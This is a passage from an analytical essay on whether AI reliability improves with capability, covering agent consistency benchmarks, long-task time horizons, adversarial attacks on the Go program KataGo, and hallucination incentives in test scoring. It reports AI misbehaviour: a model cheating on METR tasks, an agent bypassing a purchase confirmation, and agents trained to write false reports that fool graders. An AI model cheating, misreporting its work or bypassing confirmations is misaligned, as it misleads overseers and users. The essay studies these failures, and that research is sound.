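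Progress was uneven across the metrics. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most models also handled tool failures and format changes well, though many still did worse when a customer worded the same request differently. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, and so varies more from run to run.

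### Must consistency catch up as accuracy nears 100%?

Outcome consistency is the metric most directly relevant to repeated tasks. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. This formula is strict. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time scores (0.8)², or 0.64. At 95% the score is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. The shortfall from a perfect score is 4*p*(1 − *p*), so when failures are rare, each percentage point of failure lowers the score by about 0.04.

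Five runs per task are too few to measure consistency precisely. An erratic agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck and look consistent. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, its consistency score will average 0.71 over five runs, above the true value of 0.64.

The formula also means that consistency must approach 1 as accuracy does. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)², the score it would get if its failures were spread evenly over all tasks. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so an agent can still be quite erratic, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but call this point practically vacuous. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

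Constant failure also counts as consistent, and this complicates any comparison between models. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, gives scores for all 15 agents. These five cover the range of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
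| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is nearly as consistent as the best ones, mostly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. The agent in the middle for accuracy is the least consistent of all 15. A model that improves from 17% to 50% accuracy may therefore seem less reliable, when it has only begun to succeed sometimes at tasks it used to fail every time. Improving from 50% to 80% tends to raise consistency again. The four most accurate agents on the tracker are also the four most consistent, which fits the errors premise better than the headline finding does.

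The overall score also understates progress because robustness, which makes up a third of it, had little room to rise. Robustness is measured relative to an agent's own ordinary accuracy, so even the agent that fails five tasks in six scores 0.92 on it. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics this way to separate reliability from accuracy, and the choice makes sense for that purpose. But a company that only wants its backup to succeed every night cares about reliability and accuracy together.

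Even if consistency caught up, an agent could get every ordinary request right and still fail when the company changes its database, because the formula for robustness does not require the two accuracies to converge. In *New Paper*, a post about their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unattended, high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictability stops mattering. They do not think agents based on language models are on track for that. Reliability would reach 100% in about three years if its trend continued in a straight line, but they doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

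### Easy questions, asked again and again

A test on which models already score close to 100% gives a better idea of what happens near that limit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The paper compares 18 models' accuracy on a single try with a stricter score, which requires a model to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

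The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. All five could answer correctly for every group within four attempts, so they had the ability but did not always use it.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row about 89% of the time. A score of 86% does not require another flaw beyond the 3% of errors already there. But for a user who needs the right answer every time, the failure rate of one in seven is the more useful number.

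The stricter score gives no credit for constant failure, and by it better models are clearly more consistent. The gap between how often a model was right at least once and how often it was right every time was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and up to 80.1 points for others. This supports the errors premise more plainly than the Princeton results do.

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selected somewhat for difficulty, so the exam is weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general. It is a fairer way to compare single and repeated success on the same questions.

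Some kinds of error were also harder to reduce than others. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Models also struggled on *HumanSightBench* (2026), another set of visual questions that people can solve, where the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three tries. A developer who improved reasoning and neglected vision could raise average scores for some time without reducing these mistakes.

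### Whether the remaining errors form a pattern

The kind of errors that remain also matters. Suppose the company tells its database agent to delete the records of customers who have left, and runs this task 30 times, restoring the data after each run. If the agent deletes the seasonal customers every time, it has a systematic fault that staff can find and correct. But if it wrongly deletes a different handful of customers each time, there may be no single fault to find.

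Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these two kinds of error. They split a model's error into bias, which is the part that repeats, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions and programming.

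Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts were considerably more incoherent even though they were about as accurate. A long chain of steps seems to give a model more chances to go in a direction it would not take on another attempt.

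Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions, but size had a mixed effect on how systematic the remaining errors were. They became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat less so on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. The researchers found a clearer effect when they trained small models on an artificial task, imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned the goal of reaching that point faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

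The erratic share of a model's errors can rise even as the amount of erratic error falls. Suppose a model's total error falls from 20 to 5 while the erratic share rises from half to four-fifths. Erratic error then falls from 10 to 4. Hägele and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the errors premise, but they suggest that the errors that remain on hard tasks will be difficult to debug.

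A simple remedy for erratic errors is to ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. This works for answering questions, but they point out that it is less useful for an agent taking actions, because the agent usually can't undo an action such as deleting a table and try again.

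They conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which seems to favour work on competence. But they also say that this makes research on badly specified goals relatively more important, since none of their tasks had such goals. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model could stop making erratic errors and learn the training goal correctly, but the goal itself would still be wrong. The models they tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the trends in their results matter more than the levels.

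### How small errors add up over long tasks

Even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose the company asks its agent to move everything to a new database, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If one wrong step ruins the job and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 50% for 69.

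By the same calculation, if the failure rate is constant, the longest task an agent can complete with 99% reliability is about 1/69 as long as one it completes half the time (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5)). An agent with an even chance of finishing a ten-hour job would be 99% reliable only on jobs of about nine minutes or less.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that real agents roughly follow this rule. He used data from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In early 2025, time horizons were doubling about every seven months.

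If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noisy data. If horizons kept growing at the rate they were then, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further "nine" of reliability would take two more years.

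The rule assumes agents don't recover from mistakes. If the database agent caught and repaired nine out of ten wrong steps, its effective failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of success would not drop to half until about step 693. The rule also assumes every step is equally risky. If the agent has trouble only with one unusual kind of database, it may complete a hundred steps on most databases as reliably as ten.

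Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a model that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its extra parameter, *k*, equals 1 if the rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate declines. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) reported that *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6. Ord accepted the correction. An agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next part, perhaps because the task was one of the easier ones for its length.

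This means an agent does better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on tasks much shorter than it. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is (1/69)^(1/0.6), or roughly 1/1,160, of the 50% horizon. The agent with an even chance of completing a ten-hour job would then be 99% reliable only on jobs of up to about half a minute.

That figure is very uncertain. METR uses a different curve, which fits the data slightly better and, according to Ord, predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. That would be about ten minutes instead of half a minute. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but says the data aren't enough to choose between them.

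Hamilton's results also give some support to the errors premise. As models improved, *k* hardly changed, while the failure rate fell at every stage of a task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow by the same factor as the 50% horizon, even if it starts from a very low level. Growth has also sped up, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, although its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. At tenfold a year, the 99% horizon would reach a given length a little under two years after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and about three years after it if *k* is 0.6. At the older pace, the delays would be about three and a half years and six years.

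Newer measurements have not settled which delay is right, because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR could not produce a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Cheating looks more like a problem with the model's aims than with its skill, so the runs that make its competence hard to measure may be evidence of something other than a competence failure.

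Confirming high reliability also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester must see about 300 runs without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, the tester needs about 3,000. The company could collect 300 runs of its nightly backup in ten months, but not of a database migration it carries out every few years. For the migration, it would have to judge the agent from shorter jobs and a curve whose shape nobody is sure of.

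## Exploitable weaknesses in superhuman systems

If the errors premise holds for adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones, systems should become much harder to attack as they become more capable, even if nobody works specifically on resistance to attack.

The board game Go is a good test of this. Every game has a winner, so researchers can measure a program's strength precisely, and the best programs have been stronger than any human for years. Go should also favour the premise, because opponents always look for weaknesses, and a program that wins nearly all its games ought to have few left. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

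### How Wang and colleagues beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. If the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off.

KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who will win. It then plays out possible continuations and runs the network on the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

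Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It started from a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. A beginner would lose almost every game against KataGo, so they started the adversary against an early version from KataGo's training, moved it to stronger versions as it began to win, and later let KataGo search more.

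A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new adversary against that version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and it found a deeper weakness.

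In the new strategy, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a circle, which the adversary then surrounds from the outside. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones, and the adversary captures the whole circle, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Someone who used the program's confidence to decide when to check its moves would have had almost no warning.

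More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only slowly:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits per move is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096. That much search takes KataGo over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and it still lost nearly three-quarters of its games against the adversary. The adversary wins by exploiting this one weakness in KataGo. It is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

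People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine won more than 90% of these games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, and other people have since used it against several other leading Go programs.

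Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in that time.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, developer David Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits.

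In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) asked whether a more determined effort could fix the problem. Most of them worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The team wanted a program that would not make blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody could reliably beat with a small amount of computing. They tested three defences, training a new adversary against each defended program.

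The first defence was Wu's, which gave KataGo another year of practice on ring positions. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and, according to FAR.AI's own account of the research, *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. Wu added both kinds of position to KataGo's practice games in February 2024, but a further adversary still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits by making a larger ring.

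The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits with about a quarter as much computing as the defended program had used. A separate adversary, which had no contact with the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% as much computing. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race had given KataGo some protection when it searched enough.

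The third defence changed the kind of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, and Wu had suggested that such a network might have trouble following a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

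These defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing. But protection against one ring did not carry over well to the next. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might let a program practise against many more. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible, but probably not without significant changes to its design.

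### Why strength can rise while a weakness stays

KataGo learns from games against itself, in which rings rarely form. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that ring fights vary enormously in the size of the ring, the safety of the group inside it, and how much room each surrounding group has. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn how to handle them. This learning does not transfer well to rings.

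Suppose, for illustration, that a ring of stones decides one ordinary game in 10,000 and that KataGo always loses those games. Fixing this weakness would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A small improvement in how it judges openings might add a full point, so training that rewards wins will do far more to improve its openings. KataGo can keep getting stronger this way for years and still lose almost every game to an adversary that can nearly always produce a ring.

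Self-play, in which the system plays against a copy of itself, adds to the problem. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither has much reason to attack one, so their games never expose the mistake. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause because changing the network did not help, though they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would behave differently.

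In a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gave an example of what the network may be learning instead. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent cannot fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false. This rule works for nearly all groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. It is the same kind of shortcut as the database agent's reliance on the "inactive" flag, and more practice on ordinary cases would only make it seem more reliable.

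The gift attack seems to have a similar origin. Wu found that changing the repetition rule didn't affect the network's predictions in these positions. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so the network may never have learned the one shape in which the rule decides the game. But the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a mistake about a ring.

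### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, because its training includes many more examples of them. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". There are too many variations to cover by hand, and some unusual combination will still make the network fail. People can often grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks like KataGo's seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

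A better network may help more than the vision transformer did. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. The mixed network won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo models, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. It also reduced the ring attack's success from 70% to 24% in a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games. This is some support for the errors premise, since the same change made the program both stronger and harder to attack. But the test used games from an old adversary, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until somebody trained a new adversary.

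KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. Researchers would have to train a new adversary against these networks to learn whether they are also harder to exploit.

KataGo showed its ordinary strength in July 2026, when it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but the conditions heavily favoured him. He started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game, Shin opened with a long standard sequence that used up much of the board and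 then protected his lead.

The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go. A few years earlier, Pelrine had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won with the ring. The versions and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives an idea of how far a system's worst performance can fall below its usual performance.

### Image classifiers, language models and the rate of improvement

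Researchers have studied adversarial inputs longest in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, compares accuracy with and without such changes on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In early 2023, the best ordinary classifier was right 91.0% of the time. One of the best defended systems could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of pictures if an attacker made only extremely small changes, and on 54.6% if the changes could be up to three times as large, which is still too small for people to see.

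The defence also made the system less accurate on unaltered pictures. It classified 84% of them correctly, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. Gleave and colleagues call this loss a "robustness tax". If it persists, the most capable system at any time may be one whose developer has chosen to do without such defences. Those figures are now old, but in 2025 Tseng and colleagues still listed image classifiers and large language models among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

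The errors premise depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is closing. Gleave and colleagues suggest plotting both ordinary performance and resistance to attack against model size or computing power. The gap will widen as systems improve if resistance rises more slowly than ordinary performance, and will eventually close if it rises faster. In 2023 they knew of no study that had measured these rates precisely, but some earlier experiments were encouraging. Deeper networks resisted attack better while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and extra unlabelled training data helped more with altered pictures than with ordinary ones.

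The Go experiments give one rough measurement of how much more computing an attacker needs when the defender searches more. When Tseng and colleagues let the program from their arms race search four times as much, from 256 to 1,024 visits, the adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computing to learn to beat it. Most of the increase came from playing training games against a slower opponent. Over this range, extra search increased the computing needed for attack and defence at about the same rate, although this adversary made little progress when the program used 4,096 visits.

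A large public competition in 2025 tested agents built on language models and found little consistent link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

### Whether these failures matter without an attacker

Someone could accept all of this and still think it has little to do with a well-meaning assistant. KataGo's users went for years without trouble because nobody was trying to make rings. If staff give the company's database agent only honest requests, it may never receive the inputs that would make it fail. On this view, resistance to attack is a security problem caused by people, and it gives no reason to doubt that ordinary mistakes will become rarer. Gleave and colleagues partly agree, writing that an aligned system which others could exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could improve itself and fix the weakness.

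For many real systems, though, normal use includes handling input from strangers. The database agent reads delivery notes that anyone can write, and a shopping agent visits websites whose owners profit when it chooses badly. Gleave and colleagues also expect a highly capable system to attract well-resourced attackers such as governments, who may use AI to help them. Even if such a system had good intentions, attackers could trick it into acting against the people it serves.

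Their main reply is that these weaknesses matter even without a human attacker, because developers increasingly use one AI system to train or check another. Suppose the developer of the database agent uses an automated grader to score the agent's reports on its work, and trains the agent to produce more of whatever scores well. If the grader gives high marks to reports that confidently describe a backup as complete, whether or not the backup worked, training will tend to turn up such reports and reinforce them. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the agent intends any deception.

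Developers already run into this with reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Gleave and colleagues note that reward models can give high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore have to penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Human judges can also be fooled, as when a simulated robot in one experiment learned to look as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't. The Go results suggest that the system in training doesn't need to be very sophisticated to exploit such weaknesses. An adversary that began with a random network was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a version with defences.

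This challenges the argument's division of labour. The grader's error is a competence failure, but it could teach the agent the wrong aim, which is to make the backup look complete whether or not it is. Anyone who relies on AI helpers to get motivation right would need those helpers to be robust, or a method that still works when they aren't.

The risk depends on how developers use the helper. Gleave and colleagues rate it as high when the helper's scores directly shape the main system, as in training on a reward model. They rate it lower when the main system imitates human examples, since it gains little by fooling anyone, and when the helper only inspects a finished system. But a developer who keeps adjusting and retesting a system until it passes inspection may end up selecting one that fools the helper.

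The comparison with Go is also imperfect because Wang and colleagues' adversary played against a frozen program, while a developer can keep correcting a grader during training. If people notice that the agent is getting high marks for false reports, they can mark those reports down and retrain the grader. Gleave and colleagues accept that this helps as long as the trick doesn't fool the people too, but they worry that the agent could find new tricks faster than people can correct them. Wu's experience with rings supports that worry, because each round of corrections left other variations to exploit. But a grader that understands language might learn a general lesson from a correction, which KataGo's network did not.

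In 2023, Gleave and colleagues estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. By "solved" they meant only that attackers could not practically use the weaknesses to cause a catastrophe. These were subjective guesses, made before the latest models. One reason for hope was cryptography, where people broke one cipher after another until designers found some that have withstood decades of attack.

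Gleave and colleagues were more excited about alignment methods that would tolerate exploitable helpers than about having all safety researchers work on robustness. Many machine learning researchers had already spent years on robustness with modest results, while far fewer people were studying such methods. Their preference fits the comparative claim fairly well, but it depends on treating robustness as a hard problem to plan around rather than one that ordinary capability progress will solve in time.

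## Commercial incentives and feedback as sources of robustness

GPT-5.6-Sol resisted the sales tricks in a large online shop only after researchers gave it written procedures, and KataGo learned to judge most rings of stones only after its developer added them to its practice games. In both cases, somebody had to notice the weakness and work on it. According to the incentives premise, developers will do this work without prompting from safety researchers. Neither example supports the premise very well, since outside researchers found both weaknesses. But shops that steer agents and opponents who build rings are unusual, and the commercial pressure to fix everyday mistakes is much stronger.

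### What customers want and what they notice

People who use AI care a great deal about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in which over 80,000 people raised unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. This included invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. A survey of concerns doesn't measure what people will pay for, but checking uses up time that AI could save. If staff take ten minutes to write a database query and eight minutes to check an agent's version, the agent saves them at most two minutes. A developer that halved the checking time would have a much better product to sell.

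Many errors also come to light quickly once people use a system. Rabanser and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made an unauthorised purchase by bypassing the user confirmation step, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Developers had judged both agents capable in internal assessments, so everyday use revealed problems that those assessments had missed. This supports the premise, although the errors had to reach the public first.

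Complaints reach developers too. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. This is what we would expect if the premise is right. However, Mowshowitz also found the model very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, and judged it "pretty misaligned". Customers evidently complain about what look like bad aims as well as about mistakes, which weakens the case for thinking that the market will fix only the mistakes.

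### Why reality corrects beliefs more than aims

A deeper reason to expect competence to improve without special effort is that false beliefs lead to false predictions, which get in the way of almost anything an agent might be trying to do. Suppose the database agent believes a table has 10,000 rows when it has 12,000. Its next query will return a number it didn't expect. If it wrongly believes a command is reversible, it will find out when it tries to reverse it.

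An agent can have a bad aim without making any false predictions. Suppose the agent is trying to make the nightly backup look complete, whether or not it is. It can predict exactly what the staff will see, write a convincing report and succeed every night. It will find nothing in the database to show that it should have aimed for a working backup instead. Only a person who wants something different can object, and only after finding out what the agent is doing.

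Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broad version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected an AI system's capabilities to generalise much further than its alignment, because a system can learn the same general lessons about how to think and act effectively from many kinds of experience, but nothing comparable draws it towards the aims its developers intended. If he is right, researchers who work on competence are helping AI systems learn something they already learn from experience, which makes the comparative claim more plausible.

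However, real-world feedback corrects a system's false beliefs only if the system encounters their consequences. An agent that wrongly believes its backups work will find out when somebody tries to restore one, but that may not happen for years. Even then, the correction may not last beyond that job unless it gets into the agent's notes or its developer's training data. For many questions, such as the date of a minor treaty, a language model never gets feedback on whether its answer was right.

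### Tests that reward guessing

Much of the feedback language models get comes from graded tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests are a major reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so this account of how ordinary development can go wrong came partly from a leading developer's own staff.

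"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular one can't work it out. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text estimates the share that are missing from it. If 20% appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every statement in the text is true. A better learning method won't recover facts that the text doesn't contain.

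But a model can avoid a false answer by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how tests are usually scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.5 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

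The result changes if wrong answers cost something. With a penalty of 3 points, the same guess earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1

on average, so the model does better to abstain. In general, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With these penalties, answering beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above the threshold. Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers in a similar way.

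Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but it might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Four of the ten used language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

Companies compete on test scores, which is a problem for the premise that commercial incentives will make AI systems robust. If two models know exactly the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on nearly all of the main tests. Most customers would be better off with the other model, but a developer that trained its model to admit ignorance could lose sales to one that didn't. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubted that adding a few tests for hallucination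 would help much, and wanted the scoring of the main tests changed.

They point out that giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still has to respond somehow when the search finds nothing. Picking a sensible penalty for errors and keeping it secret isn't enough either. A model can't set the right confidence threshold for answering unless it is told how much harm an error would do, and that varies by use. A wrong date of birth is harmless in a pub quiz, but in a hospital's records it could match a patient with somebody else's allergies.

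### How often leading models guess

Since then, commercial testers have begun to penalise wrong answers. One is Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models on quality and price. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test asks factual questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more likely than not to be right.

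The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%, because it got 10 wrong out of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is competent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

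The rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

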